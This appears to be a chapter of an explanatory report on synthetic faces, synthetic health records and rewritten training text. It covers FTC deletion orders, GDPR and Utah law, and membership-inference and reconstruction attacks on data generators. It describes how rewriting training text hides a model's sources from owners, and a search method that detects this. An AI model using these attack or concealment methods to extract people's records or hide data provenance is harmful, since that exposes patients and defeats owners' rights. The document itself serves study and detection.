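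### The orders against Everalbum and Kurbo

Everalbum, which ran the photo storage app Ever, had told users that it would not apply face recognition to their pictures unless they switched the feature on, according to the privacy group EPIC (2021). But only some users, in Illinois, Texas and Washington state, had a choice. The feature was already on for everyone else, and they could not turn it off. The FTC also alleged that Everalbum misled people about whether it kept their photographs after they deactivated their accounts.

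The settlement, announced in January 2021, required Everalbum to delete the photographs and "any models or algorithms developed in whole or in part using Biometric Information" from Ever's users (order quoted in Haislmaier and Sudentas, 2021). Rohit Chopra, then an FTC commissioner, wrote that Everalbum would have to "forfeit the fruits of its deception" (statement quoted by the World Privacy Forum). In earlier settlements, Google paid $170 million over children's data and Facebook paid $5 billion over its privacy controls, but both kept their algorithms, according to the Harvard JOLT Digest.

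The FTC used the same remedy in 2022 against Kurbo, a weight-loss app for children, and its owner WW International, formerly Weight Watchers. The agency alleged that Kurbo had collected children's data without their parents' permission. The companies had to delete the data and the models they had built with it. Both cases ended in settlements, so no court has had to decide how far such an order extends.

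### Would an order reach the synthetic images?

Suppose Everalbum had trained a generator on its users' photographs, published 500,000 synthetic faces and trained a new recogniser on those faces. The order would clearly cover the generator, because it is a model developed using the users' biometric information.

The order is harder to apply to the synthetic images, because a picture is neither a model nor an algorithm. Two of the order's definitions might still cover them. *Biometric information* includes "copies of an individual's facial or other physical features", as the law firm Weil quotes it. That would cover a synthetic face that reproduces a real user's, but not a face that belongs to nobody. The order also required Everalbum to delete the *face embeddings* of users who had not consented to them. Perkins Coie, another law firm, quotes the definition as data "derived in whole or in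 part from an image of an individual's face". Read literally, this describes every image the generator made. But an embedding is normally a list of numbers, and Everalbum could argue that the order's drafters did not have pictures in mind. The order would probably not cover most of the images.

The answer for the new recogniser depends on the word "using". Everalbum would say that it had used only synthetic faces. The FTC would reply that the users' photographs contributed "in part", through the generator, and that if this did not count, any company could keep what it gained by deception by adding one step. The FTC has the stronger argument as long as the same company took every step.

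The order would not apply to an unconnected company that had downloaded the 500,000 faces and trained its own model, because that company was not a party to the settlement and had made no promises to Ever's users. Whitney and Norman's fear is justified in this case. The FTC could narrow the gap if its future orders named synthetic data and the models trained on it, and required the offender to withdraw the dataset and notify everyone who has a copy.

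### Withdrawing one photograph

An order like Everalbum's follows wrongdoing by the company, so people who simply change their minds have to start the process alone. To leave FFHQ, they must find their picture by searching for the Flickr username of whoever uploaded it. If a friend took the photograph, they need that friend's help, because the uploader has to delete the picture, make it private, change its licence or add a tag that refuses computer-vision research, and then email NVIDIA.

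Few people seem to complete these steps. Harvey found that by August 2023, 7,734 of the 67,646 photographs behind FFHQ were no longer public on Flickr but were still in the dataset, up from 3,262 in 2019. Even if NVIDIA deletes a picture, other websites still host copies of the collection. The portrait model has also already been trained on the picture, and DCFace's mixer was initialised with that model's parameters. Developers who have never heard of the man then train recognisers on DCFace's synthetic images.

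He also has no particular synthetic image to ask for. Borsukiewicz and colleagues looked at the ten real photographs closest to each synthetic image and found that they most often showed six to eight different people. This suggests that few synthetic images derive from one person alone, although resemblance does not prove which photographs shaped an image.

Computing power is less of an obstacle than it might seem. Training DCFace's mixer took eight hours on two graphics processors, and generating 500,000 images took about 20 hours on one. Its makers could rebuild the dataset every few months without the withdrawn photographs, although the portrait model would need retraining too. They would need records that hardly anyone keeps:

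- **For each photograph,** a permanent number, the terms of the permission, and whether it came from the photographer, the person pictured or both. FFHQ already lists the uploader, the licence and a digital fingerprint of each file, but nothing about the person pictured.
- **For each model,** the numbers of the photographs it learned from and the names of any earlier models it was built on.
- **For each synthetic image,** the version of the generator and any direct inputs. DCFace's makers could do this exactly. They had about 470,000 style photographs for 500,000 images, so withdrawing one would typically identify a single image to delete.
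- **For each release,** a list of recipients and a licence that obliges them to switch to the corrected version by a set date.

A public summary of training sources would not be detailed enough for this, and the full record is itself sensitive. Harvey objects that FFHQ's metadata file already discloses real names. A trusted body could hold the names and pass on only the numbers. Whitney and Norman say consent is difficult, if not impossible, to carry across several degrees of separation, and it probably is impossible for copies that strangers have already downloaded.

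### People who were never photographed

Even perfect records would protect only the people in the pictures. Cofone and colleagues treat reidentification and leakage as harms to individuals in the data, and discuss harms from inferences about groups separately. Their point about inferring the sexual orientation of people outside the source data has a close parallel in face recognition. Rite Aid's system harmed the shoppers it wrongly flagged, whether or not they appeared in its training data, because it handled faces like theirs badly.

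Whitney and Norman cite the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen, who argues that data connects a person to everyone who shares the features a system relies on, as well as to the company that collects it. One person's agreement can therefore expose others who were never asked and so have no consent to withdraw.

The two kinds of harm call for different remedies, which can conflict. A woman in the training photographs may want her picture removed, partly because, as Whitney and Norman note, recognisers get better at identifying the people they were trained on. The shopper needs accurate results for faces like hers, and limits on what a shop may do with a match. If many women from a small minority withdrew their photographs, the system could make more mistakes when used on women from that minority.

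Developers often present synthetic data as the solution to underrepresentation, since a generator can supply as many faces from a neglected group as they want. Whitney and Norman call the superficial version of this *diversity-washing*. One of them asked a commercial tool for faces of randomly chosen race and received mostly white people. The tool offered no variations for Asian or Middle Eastern people or for Black women. Microsoft's Face Synthetics contains 100,000 synthetic people, but they derive from 511 scans, including only 30 of Black men. Any variety among the dataset's Black men comes from those 30 scans and from the designers' choices of hair, expression and clothing.

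DCFace has a similar weakness. Software classified 66% of its portraits as White and 4.6% as Black, and Kim and colleagues then selected equal numbers from five ethnic groups. Selecting portraits this way balances the count, but it cannot add kinds of faces that the portrait model never learned to generate. Balancing made almost no difference to accuracy on five standard tests. That result is hard to interpret because the tests mainly measure how well a recogniser handles changes in pose and age. A developer who wants to claim that a system works equally well for everyone has to measure its errors on real people from each group.

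### What synthetic faces replace

The case for synthetic faces is strongest when the alternative is scraping more photographs. In their 2025 review, Borsukiewicz and colleagues list 16 collections of real faces used for training. The makers of ten no longer distribute them, largely for legal and ethical reasons. Developers who cannot use synthetic faces may turn to unofficial copies or collect new photographs, while those with a generator can keep working without using photographs of more people.

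Synthetic faces are also good enough for many purposes. A recogniser trained on VariFace, the best synthetic set in the review, averaged 94.1% on the five standard tests, against 94.7% for one trained on CASIA-WebFace, a real set of about the same size. With twelve times as many images, VariFace reached 95.7%. Recognisers trained on the largest real collections still did better, with up to 99.1% on three of the tests against 97.2% for VariFace.

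However, synthetic data also prolongs the use of collections that would otherwise fall out of use. CASIA-WebFace is one of the ten that are no longer distributed, and four of the nine synthetic datasets in the table above derive from it. Even properly sourced synthetic faces can later come to depend on scraped photographs. Microsoft built DigiFace-1M from scans of 511 people who had agreed to take part, but its faces look artificial, and recognisers trained on it averaged 83.5% accuracy. Digi2Real, a later dataset, made the same kind of faces more realistic using a model trained on 42 million scraped photographs, and accuracy rose to 88.1%. A buyer told only about the 511 volunteers would not know that the improvement depended on scraped photographs.

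Defenders can also say that nobody asks permission for every average computed from public photographs, and that privacy law often accepts grounds other than consent. Microsoft could ask 511 people, but no one could ask the two million in the largest of these collections. If each of them contributes almost nothing to any synthetic face, giving each a veto seems excessive. This argument is persuasive for a study of how lighting changes the appearance of a face, but weaker for systems that identify people, because many of those pictured would most want to refuse that use.

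A developer who rejects a general duty to ask for consent can still respect existing refusals. NVIDIA had ruled out facial recognition before DCFace appeared, and more than 3,000 of the photographs behind FFHQ were no longer public on Flickr by 2019. The publisher of the portrait model could have passed on NVIDIA's condition in one line of its documentation.

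## How European law and Utah law classify synthetic data

Privacy laws mostly protect *personal data*, which is information about people who could be identified. If a synthetic file is personal data, whoever holds it owes duties to the people in the source, who can ask for a copy of their data or have it deleted. If the file is anonymous, nearly all of these duties and rights disappear. The European Union decides case by case whether a synthetic file is personal data, whereas Utah excludes synthetic data as a category from its privacy law. Suppose the hospital with the 1,000 blood-disorder patients is in Dublin, and a company in Utah later makes an identical file.

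### Means reasonably likely to be used

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an "identified or identifiable" person. To decide whether someone is identifiable, a regulator considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation that holds the data or by anyone else. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, lists factors to consider in its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024). They include what other information a person could get, how much time and money that would take, and what technology exists or is developing.

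Since 2014, European regulators have also asked three questions about any dataset that its holder calls anonymous:

- **Singling out:** can someone isolate one person in the data?
- **Linking:** can someone connect records about the same person, within the file or across files?
- **Inference:** can someone deduce a fact about a person from the other values?

If every answer is no, the data may count as anonymous. If any answer is yes, the data may still be anonymous, but the risk needs a thorough evaluation.

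Suppose one row of the Dublin file names the village of the woman with porphyria, though everything else in the row is invented. The village name singles her out, and a neighbour links it to her and infers that she has a blood disorder. This takes one search and no expertise, so a regulator could easily find it reasonably likely. If the hospital removes the village names, only subtler attacks remain, and it is much harder to say how likely anyone is to try them.

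The three questions are due for revision. On July 7, 2026, the EDPB adopted a draft of its *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), which will replace the 2014 opinion once it is final. According to PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3 part framework for ad data* (2026), the draft also covers re-identification through inference. Inside Privacy's *EDPB publishes draft guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) describes two routes to anonymity. Either the information does not "relate" to an individual, or nobody can identify the individual it relates to. Synthetic data may not qualify under the first route, because a record of an invented patient can still reveal something about a real person, as the row with the village name does about a real woman.

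### The same file in different hands

The draft guidelines follow *EDPS v SRB*, a ruling by the EU's highest court that Stalla-Bourdillon calls a landmark in *Between nuance and caution*. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), invited the bank's former shareholders and creditors to comment on whether they should get compensation. The SRB passed some comments to the consultancy Deloitte in *pseudonymised* form, with codes in place of names. Several people complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU bodies, agreed with them.

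The Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025) summarises the ruling of September 4, 2025 that pseudonymised data is not personal data for every holder in every case, since a recipient may have no realistic way to identify anyone. The case concerned an agency that collected people's comments and passed them to Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The Court judged the agency's duty to inform people from the agency's own position when it collected the comments, so the agency had to tell them about the transfer even if Deloitte could not have identified anybody. The Court set aside a lower court's judgment in the agency's favour and sent the case back.

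The ruling concerned real people's comments, and most synthetic files are further removed from their sources, but its reasoning still helps with the Dublin file. The hospital has the original records and the generator, so it may be able to trace a row back to a patient when the drug company cannot. The file could then be personal data for the hospital but anonymous for the company. The hospital would still have to tell patients what it does with their records, even though the company could not identify them.

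A file's status can also change when new people get access to it. If the company publishes the file, the neighbour can search it too. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) gives a harder example from genetics, where a relative's DNA can help identify someone in a dataset even if no relative receives the dataset. Porphyria is often inherited, so a file that included genetic variants would raise this problem for the woman.

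In November 2025 the European Commission proposed writing this holder-by-holder approach into the GDPR's definition of personal data. The member states' position would instead keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced that position on October 21, 2026. The Council still has to negotiate with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to GDPR-OMNIBUS's *Data Privacy Ranking*. For now, the existing definition applies, interpreted in light of the Court's ruling.

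The Council also wants to make AI training easier, and the campaign group noyb says in *AI* (2026) that the Council's position creates massive loopholes for AI. Such a change could matter more to the hospital's patients than the definition does, because it could affect the stage at which a developer uses their real records.

### A lawful ground for making the file

In the EU too, training the generator counts as processing personal data, even if the resulting file is perfectly anonymous. The hospital therefore needs one of the GDPR's six lawful grounds before it starts. Consent is one of them. Another is *legitimate interest*, for which the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), final since November 10, 2026, set three conditions:

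1. The interest must be lawful, clearly stated and present. Letting a company study a treatment without seeing patients' records would probably qualify, but a vague hope that the file might be useful one day would not.
2. The hospital must need the personal data, meaning that no less intrusive method would reasonably work as well. If the company could send its program to the hospital and get back only the results, as with the Census Bureau's validation service, the hospital would have to explain why it didn't do that.
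3. The patients' interests and rights must not outweigh the hospital's interest. Their reasonable expectations count here, so a file for research into blood diseases is easier to justify than one for marketing.

The hospital has to make and document this assessment before it trains anything, and patients have a right to object.

The Dublin hospital cannot rely on legitimate interest alone, because the GDPR prohibits processing health data unless a further exception applies, such as explicit consent. The EDPB cites a ruling that extends this prohibition to an entire dataset if it contains even one sensitive item that the collector could not separate out. The EDPB's Opinion does not settle how these rules apply to AI models or when a new purpose is compatible with the one for which people first gave their data.

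European regulators also recommend synthetic data. The EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), another draft, advises developers to consider it before they collect personal data from websites, and to replace some or all of the real data with it afterwards where feasible. This reduces what a developer collects and keeps. But if another company trained the generator on scraped pages, the scraping has already happened, and that company, rather than the developer, needs a lawful ground for it.

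### When the generator itself is personal data

In Opinion 28/2024, which responded to a question from the Irish regulator, the EDPB said that an AI model trained on personal data is not always anonymous, because information about people can remain "absorbed" in its parameters. Some models can never be anonymous, such as one fine-tuned to imitate a particular person's voice.

Other models are anonymous only if the likelihood of someone extracting personal data directly from the model and the likelihood of someone obtaining it through queries, even by accident, are both "insignificant for any data subject". Because the test covers "any" data subject, a generator that exposes the woman with porphyria is not anonymous, even if attacks on it look harmless on average.

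The Opinion also affects how the hospital should test and release its generator. Regulators may demand less testing of a model that only employees can use than of a public one. If the generator resists a known attack, that shows only that it resists that attack. The hospital also has to document its work, even if its whole aim was to make the data anonymous. Ideally its file would record which attacks it expected, what it did about each source of data, who tested the model and what they found. If a regulator cannot confirm from these records that the measures worked, it can find that the hospital has breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if nobody has extracted a patient's record. European law therefore comes close to requiring a good practice in provenance, although the record is for the regulator and the company need not receive all of it.

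The board was writing about models, which include generators but not synthetic files, so the general test applies to a file directly. The results can differ, since the hospital's generator may leak personal data even if a particular file it produced does not.

### A generator built on stolen records

Suppose a data broker trains the generator on records stolen from the hospital. The EDPB distinguishes three situations for models built on unlawfully processed data:

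- **The broker keeps using a generator that contains personal data.** A regulator can order the broker to delete the stolen records, and the unlawful training may make the later use unlawful too.
- **The broker sells that generator to a drug company.** The company should have made a suitable check on where the model came from, for example whether the data came from a breach or a court had already found a violation. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk to the people in the data.
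- **The broker makes the generator truly anonymous before anyone puts it to further use.** If running it involves no personal data, the GDPR does not apply to its operation, and the theft should not affect the lawfulness of that later use.

Regulators can still punish the original misuse in every case. They can impose a fine, order retraining or, if proportionate, have the whole dataset or the model erased. National law may go further. The board mentions an Italian rule against using data processed in breach of data protection law.

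The third situation is close to a legal description of laundering. The patients never agreed to this, and their objection to a company profiting from their stolen records still stands. Yet a buyer of the anonymous generator can use it regardless of the theft. By contrast, the American order against Everalbum required the company to delete its models because of how it had obtained the photographs, whether or not the models still revealed anyone's face.

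The European position has a reasonable defence. The GDPR protects people through control over their personal data, so a model that contains none leaves a regulator with nothing to protect. The model's buyer may also have had no part in the theft. This defence is persuasive about confidentiality but does little to address consent, because the broker can sell the model before a regulator acts and keep the money. Much then depends on regulators scrutinising the claim of anonymity, and the board warns that merely asserting it is not enough.

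### Judging a file by its generator

Ganev and De Cristofaro (2026) argue in *Rethinking Anonymity Claims in Synthetic Data Generation* that regulators should check a claim of anonymity by considering everything the generator could reveal, rather than by examining one synthetic file. Early vendors used a generator once, handed over the file and discarded the generator. Many now sell access to the generator, so customers can produce as many files as they like or request more records of a particular kind of patient. Even if one file reveals nothing about a real patient, a later one might, for example if a customer keeps requesting records of people with rare diseases in small places.

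They match each of the regulators' questions with a kind of attack:

| Legal question | Attack | What success would mean for the woman |
|---|---|---|
| Singling out | *Differencing*: look for oddly specific outputs that keep recurring, then compare the generator's behaviour with and without a person's record | The generator keeps producing a patient with her rare combination of facts, and stops if the hospital leaves her out |
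| Linking | Membership inference | An attacker can tell that her record was in the source |
| Inference | Attribute inference | Someone who knows her age and home can guess her diagnosis better because her record was in the source |
| All of these | Reconstruction | An attacker recovers her whole record |

A successful attack is evidence that the hospital has not dealt with the corresponding risk, but Ganev and De Cristofaro do not specify a success rate at which data stops being anonymous.

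The third row usefully narrows the legal question. A literal ban on inference would rule out any synthetic file that preserves the link between age and illness, even though preserving such links is the reason for making the file. Ganev and De Cristofaro count only what an attacker learns because a person was in the source data, much as in the comparisons between participants and outsiders.

Membership inference is a looser match for linking. It connects a person to the training data, but the regulators' question also covers joining a synthetic file to another dataset, such as an electoral register. Ganev and De Cristofaro acknowledge this and offer the attack as a practical stand-in.

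They conclude that synthesis alone is not enough to anonymise data, and that adding differential privacy can be enough in suitable circumstances but adding similarity checks cannot. The attacks on hospital and income records contradict an earlier claim by the European Commission's research centre that synthesis made any attack "virtually impossible" because the original records were no longer there.

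Similarity checks can themselves leak private data. Vendors often compare each file a customer generates with the real records and show the customer a privacy score. One common score is the share of synthetic rows that exactly match a source record. If a customer could generate a file with a single row and saw a score of 100%, they would know that the row was a real patient's record. Ganev and De Cristofaro describe an attack that uses such scores to reconstruct records.

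The argument is strongest for services that let customers use the generator. It is weaker if the hospital publishes one file and deletes the generator, because the company then has only the file. Under *EDPS v SRB*, the company's own duties depend on the means realistically available to it. The generator still matters, because the attacker in the linkage game needed only the synthetic file, some similar records and knowledge of the type of generator.

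### How capable an attacker to assume

SYNTHIA, the European project on synthetic health data, takes a more relaxed view of attackers. In SYNTHIA's *Navigating the Grey Zone*, published in April 2026, Vibeke Binz Vallevik and Serena Elizabeth Marshall of the assurance company DNV discuss their legal analysis of synthetic data in healthcare. They say that synthetic data can very often count as anonymous, depending on how its makers generated it and what else its holder can find out. They judge the risk by three factors:

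- **Opportunity:** what data an attacker could get hold of.
- **Motivation:** what the attacker would gain.
- **Effort:** how much time, money and skill the attack would take.

By these factors, the neighbour's search for the village name is a more serious risk than an attack by an insurer. The neighbour may be motivated only by curiosity, but the search takes almost no effort. An insurer might have the opportunity and a financial motive, but it would have to put a lot of effort into training many generators to learn something it could probably find out by asking the woman. The hospital could reasonably release the file after removing the village names, if nothing else in it were as easy to exploit.

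Vallevik objects to assuming that an attacker has access to all possible data and says that only realistic access matters, a standard close to the wording of the law. Ganev and De Cristofaro would answer that regulators already expect a holder to consider a motivated intruder with suitable resources, and that a holder has to repeat the assessment because attacks improve. They disagree mostly about what counts as reasonable effort, which European law does not quantify.

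The law is clearer about whom a holder has to protect. SYNTHIA's factors describe attackers and are easy to apply to a typical patient, but the EDPB's test for models requires the risk to be insignificant for everyone in the data. A hospital can consider only realistic attackers, but it still has to apply the factors to its most unusual patients, whose records are the easiest to recognise.

Both researchers think the uncertainty does harm. Hospitals that cannot tell whether a file is "anonymous enough" tend not to share it, which slows research. Marshall wants regulators to set clearer thresholds.

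### Utah's fixed category

Utah's AI Policy Act, in force since May 1, 2024, explicitly excluded synthetic data from the state's general privacy law, according to Akin Gump's *Utah Updates Consumer Privacy and Protection Acts with AI-Focused Provisions* (2024). The current text of Utah Code's *Definitions* describes synthetic data as data "generated by computer algorithms or statistical models" that "does not contain personal data". Under the same definitions, deidentified data "includes synthetic data", and personal data does not include deidentified data. A new version of the definitions takes effect on January 1, 2027, apparently because of a bill on data from motor vehicles.

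A hospital is a poor test of this law, because the Act exempts much of the health information that federal rules already govern, as Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Utah Consumer Privacy Act* shows. Suppose instead that a large health-app company holds the same 1,000 records, including the woman's, and generates the same file. The company still has duties regarding the original records. For the synthetic file, most of them fall away:

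- **Individual rights.** Users can ask whether a company has their personal data, get a copy of it, have it deleted and, since July 2026, have it corrected, as Bass, Berry & Sims' *Slalom through sensitive data* explains. None of these rights applies to the synthetic file.
- **Sale.** The Act defines a sale as an exchange of personal data for money. Selling the file is therefore not a sale, and users cannot opt out of it.
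- **Sensitive data.** A diagnosis is sensitive only if it is personal data, so the diagnoses in the file are not.
- **Tracing people.** Under Utah Code's *Processing deidentified data or pseudonymous data* (2026), the company does not have to reidentify deidentified data in order to comply with the Act.

The holder of other deidentified data must take reasonable measures to stop anyone from connecting it to a person, promise publicly not to try, and bind every recipient by contract to do the same. It is unclear whether these conditions apply to synthetic data. Because the legislature added synthetic data in a separate clause, a company could argue that its synthetic file qualifies as deidentified automatically. A user's lawyer could argue that the clause only lists synthetic data as a kind that can qualify if its holder meets the conditions. If the company is right, these duties pass to each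 recipient of other deidentified data but not to recipients of synthetic data.

The definition also requires that synthetic data not contain personal data, which means information "linked or reasonably linkable" to an identifiable person. The row with the village name may well be linkable to the woman. On this reading, the file is not synthetic data in Utah, even though a generator invented every patient in it. The company would reply that the exclusion is pointless if it has to assess the risk anyway. It could also point to the circular wording, since personal data excludes deidentified data, which includes synthetic data. The user's lawyer has the better argument, because the company's reading gives the words "does not contain personal data" almost no effect.

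It is too early to call Utah's approach an American trend. Zhao and colleagues write that US statutes increasingly treat synthetic data as non-personal, but they cite only Utah's. Virginia and Colorado passed general privacy laws before Utah did, and neither gave synthetic data its own category. Under those laws as first enacted, a synthetic file had to meet the ordinary definition of deidentified data to count as non-personal.

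### Certainty and incentives

One argument for a fixed category is that it makes planning easier. A company that knows the legal result in advance can decide whether a generator is worth buying, and a small clinic does not need to hire a team to test the data with privacy attacks before sharing a file. Another is that it gives companies a reason to use synthetic data, which costs money and loses accuracy. If the law treated it exactly like the original records, many companies would use the originals. SYNTHIA's report of hesitant hospitals supports the case for a fixed category, because patients don't benefit from a file that hospitals are afraid to share.

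Utah's incentive rewards the use of a generator regardless of how well it protects people. If "synthetic" describes only the method, a file made with an epsilon of 1 gets the same exemption as a file from an overfitted generator. The overfitted generator may be cheaper, and its output may look more accurate. A court could prevent this by enforcing the condition that the file contain no personal data, but companies would then still have to assess the risk. It is hard to see how Utah's rule could both offer certainty and exclude dangerous files.

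Case-by-case assessment focuses on the risks that a use of data creates, as Cofone and colleagues think the law should, rather than on whether the data is "real" or synthetic. In practice it can be nearly as loose as Utah's rule. Zhao and colleagues point out that European frameworks rarely require organisations to test the data with an attack, state a threat model or meet a numerical limit on risk. An organisation can run a distance check, record the data as anonymous and face no further scrutiny unless a regulator investigates.

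European law also gives organisations an incentive to protect privacy, because the GDPR does not apply to anonymous data. Stronger protection makes it safer to claim that exemption. This is a better incentive than Utah's, but it works only if organisations can predict which files will count as anonymous.

A *safe harbour* could combine the advantages of both approaches. Regulators could presume that a file is anonymous if its maker used differential privacy below a stated epsilon, or if specified attacks succeeded no more often against the most exposed people in the source data than against people outside it. Other files would still get an individual assessment. A clinic could then buy a generator that meets the standard, and a vendor would have a reason to build one. Regulators would have to revise the list of attacks as methods improve and say how each revision affects files already in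 circulation.

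## Rewritten text and the record of where training data came from

A European regulator can demand a developer's records, but an author who suspects that an AI company trained a language model on her articles usually has only the model and her own text. She therefore looks for signs that the model was trained on her wording. She may find no such signs if the company trained only on versions of the articles that another model had rewritten.

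Li, Ye and colleagues call this practice data laundering in *Combating Data Laundering in LLM Training* (2026). The developer can then truthfully say that it never trained on the originals. Li and colleagues simulated the practice and do not accuse any company of it.

### How an owner tests for her own text

Training makes the words a model learned from more probable. An owner can measure this through the *loss*, which is low when the model finds a text easy to predict. For a text *x* of *n* tokens,

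loss(*x*) = −(1/*n*) × Σ log P(*x*ᵢ | the tokens before *x*ᵢ).

If the model gives every token a probability of one half, the loss is 0.69. If it gives every token one twentieth, the loss is 3.0. Stock phrases have a low loss anyway, so the owner needs a comparison:

1. She gathers the texts she suspects the developer of using, and reference texts of the same kind that the model cannot have seen, such as unpublished drafts.
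2. She calculates the model's loss on each text.
3. If the suspected texts have clearly lower losses than the reference texts, the model probably learned from them.

Li and colleagues tried this on Llama-2, an open model from Meta. They fine-tuned the model on half of a set of 200 Wikipedia texts and kept the other half for reference. The loss test separated the two halves perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. They then had GPT-4o rewrite the texts in a lyrical style with vivid imagery, fine-tuned the model on the rewritten half, and tested it with the originals as before. The AUC fell to 0.539, and the AUCs of four related tests fell to between 0.52 and 0.60. With the threshold set to flag 5% of the unused texts, the loss test caught every used text before the rewriting and 4% of them afterwards.

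With 100 texts in each group, chance alone typically moves an AUC about 0.04 from 0.5, so 0.539 is not evidence of a difference between the groups. The model may well have learned the facts in the articles, but the loss measures how well it predicts their wording, and a lyrical version shares little of that wording.

Rewriting in other styles left the source easier to detect. On a different model, Pythia, the average AUC across the tests was 0.795 for articles rewritten as formal business emails and 0.538 for articles rewritten as poems. It was only 0.570 when the instruction was just to smooth the transitions between sentences without adding information. An owner therefore can't tell from how drastic a rewrite seems whether her test will still work.

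The perfect score before rewriting depended heavily on the experiment's conditions. The model trained on the same 100 texts 30 times, whereas a developer's main training run may include an article only once among trillions of words. When Akkus and colleagues tested court opinions from Pythia's original training data, which had not been rewritten, four attacks did no better than guessing. Much of the text that large models train on may leave no evidence of its use, even without rewriting.

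### Guessing the style of the rewriting

If the model memorised the rewritten articles, the owner could test it with similar rewrites instead of the originals. But she doesn't know the style. Li and colleagues propose a search, which they call *synthesis data reversion*:

1. The owner starts with 23 *registers*, or kinds of writing, such as news reports, recipes, sermons and legal terms. A helper model turns the first sentences of a few of her texts into typical openings for each register.
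2. She gives these openings to the suspected model. A model trained on sermons should continue the opening of a sermon more confidently than the opening of a recipe. She keeps the five registers with the most confident continuations.
3. The helper rewrites all her texts, and all the reference texts, in each of the five. She runs the loss test on the rewrites and keeps the register that best separates the two groups.
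4. The helper compares the model's continuations with its own rewrites and suggests finer instructions, such as denser imagery. She adopts a suggestion only if it improves the separation.

In the trials that varied the length of the search, it cost about $7 to $39 in GPT-4o fees and took at most 14 hours.

Li and colleagues tested it on three families of open models, using ten rewriting instructions that they had chosen to fall outside the 23 registers. These are the averages for the loss test:

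| Model | AUC with originals | AUC with inferred rewrites | Used texts caught with originals | Used texts caught with inferred rewrites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 0.627 | 0.755 | 9.2% | 22.9% |
| Falcon | 0.644 | 0.712 | 11.5% | 20.2% |
| Llama-2 | 0.645 | 0.736 | 11.1% | 26.9% |

The last two columns show results with false alarms allowed on 5% of the unused texts. Llama-2's starting figure is higher here than the 0.539 above because these figures are averages over ten styles. The search also helped when a different language model had rewritten the texts. When people had rewritten rude sentences as polite ones, the search improved the loss test but made one of the other tests worse.

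The results are much better evidence about a collection than about a single article. Suppose a publisher has 1,000 articles and a developer rewrote and used 100 of them. At Pythia's rates, the improved test would flag 23 of the 100 used articles and 45 of the 900 unused ones, so two accusations in three would be false. With false alarms limited to 1%, no version of the test caught more than about 11% of the used texts. But over 100 used and 100 unused texts, an AUC of 0.755 differs from 0.5, the score for guessing, by about six times the typical chance variation, and the unaided test's 0.627 differs by about three times. A publisher with a large archive could therefore often show that some of it had been used, though a writer could not show this for a single essay.

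The search could find a separation that isn't real, because it picks the rewrite that best separates the owner's texts from the references and then measures the separation on the same texts. Li and colleagues checked for this by running the search on a model that had not learned from the texts in any form. The AUC stayed between 0.44 and 0.50, no better than chance, so the search did not produce a false separation. The check covered only one model and two collections. A court would be wise to require the owner to choose the style using half of her texts and run the final test on the other half.

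The search can also choose the wrong style. When the developer had rewritten articles as Facebook posts, the search chose lists of frequently asked questions, and when the developer had rewritten them as business emails, it chose encyclopedia entries. The test still worked because the rewrites only have to be close enough, but the owner could not use the result to tell a court how the developer had rewritten the articles. Li and colleagues name the coarse list of registers as their main limitation. A more basic obstacle for owners is that every version of the test needs the probabilities the model assigns to a text, which many commercial chat services do not reveal.

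Rewriting an article does not change the developer's obligations under its licence, including any ban on AI training. But the owner can no longer show that anyone broke the licence, so nobody can enforce those obligations. They are hidden, like the consent terms that never reached the buyer of the hospital's file.

### Which rewrites wrong the owner

Some rewrites wrong nobody. As the law firm Goodwin (2025) puts it, US copyright protects creative expression and not data points. If a newspaper reports that a mayor resigned on Tuesday after an audit, anyone may restate that fact in new words, and an AI developer may use a model to generate a thousand versions of it. The newspaper does not own the fact, even though it invested in uncovering it.

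Copyright protects somewhat more than the exact words. American law gives authors control over adaptations such as translations and abridgements, so a paraphrase that follows an essay sentence by sentence and keeps its structure and choice of examples may infringe even if it repeats no phrase. The lyrical Wikipedia articles carry a milder duty, because Wikipedia's licence lets anyone adapt its text and publish the result if they credit the source and use the same licence. Anyone who publishes a rewrite and conceals its source breaks the requirement to give credit.

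The developer also has to copy an article before a model can rewrite it. Under American law, whether that copy is fair use is a separate question from whether the rewrite infringes. In the European Union, rights owners can reserve their work against text and data mining. A commercial developer then generally needs permission to make the first copy, however different the rewrite is from the original. The reservation is usually in a file on the website that crawlers read, so it does not accompany the rewrite.

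Detecting that a source was used therefore doesn't establish that the use was wrong. The search by Li and colleagues would flag a model trained on bare restatements of the newspaper's facts as readily as one trained on lightly reworded copies of its essays.

Confidentiality, unlike copyright, mainly protects the facts in a text rather than its wording. A rewrite of a doctor's letter about the woman with porphyria might change every sentence and comply fully with copyright law, yet still breach her confidentiality by keeping the diagnosis. This is why it mattered that, in the experiment with the invented medicine, a faithful paraphrase kept the drug's name.

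### What California requires

If testing a model can't show whether it was trained on an owner's text, the owner has to rely on the developer's account of the training data, which increasingly has to cover generated text. Kapania, Ballard and colleagues (2025), in *Examining the Expanding Role of Synthetic Data Throughout the AI Development Pipeline*, interviewed 29 practitioners and experts at 14 American organisations and found that models were producing data for other models at nearly every stage of development. Practitioners mostly checked that data by looking over a few examples.

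Since January 1, 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers of publicly available generative AI to post a summary of their training data. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024), an unofficial copy of the law, lists twelve topics for the summary, including the sources or owners of the datasets, whether they contain copyrighted or personal material, and how the developer modified them. Under the twelfth topic, the developer must say whether it used synthetic data generation and may also say what for.

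It does not have to name the generator or the data behind it. This is odd, because the law defines synthetic data generation as a process in which "seed data are used to create artificial data", so the legislature knew that the seed data existed but did not require anyone to identify it.

An owner of rewritten articles could still argue that the developer must disclose their use. The summary must cover the datasets used in the system's "development", which could include the original articles even if the final model wasn't trained on them. It must also cover modifications, and having a model rewrite the articles looks like one. But the summary only has to be high-level, so a developer could probably meet both requirements by mentioning publicly available data and some processing.

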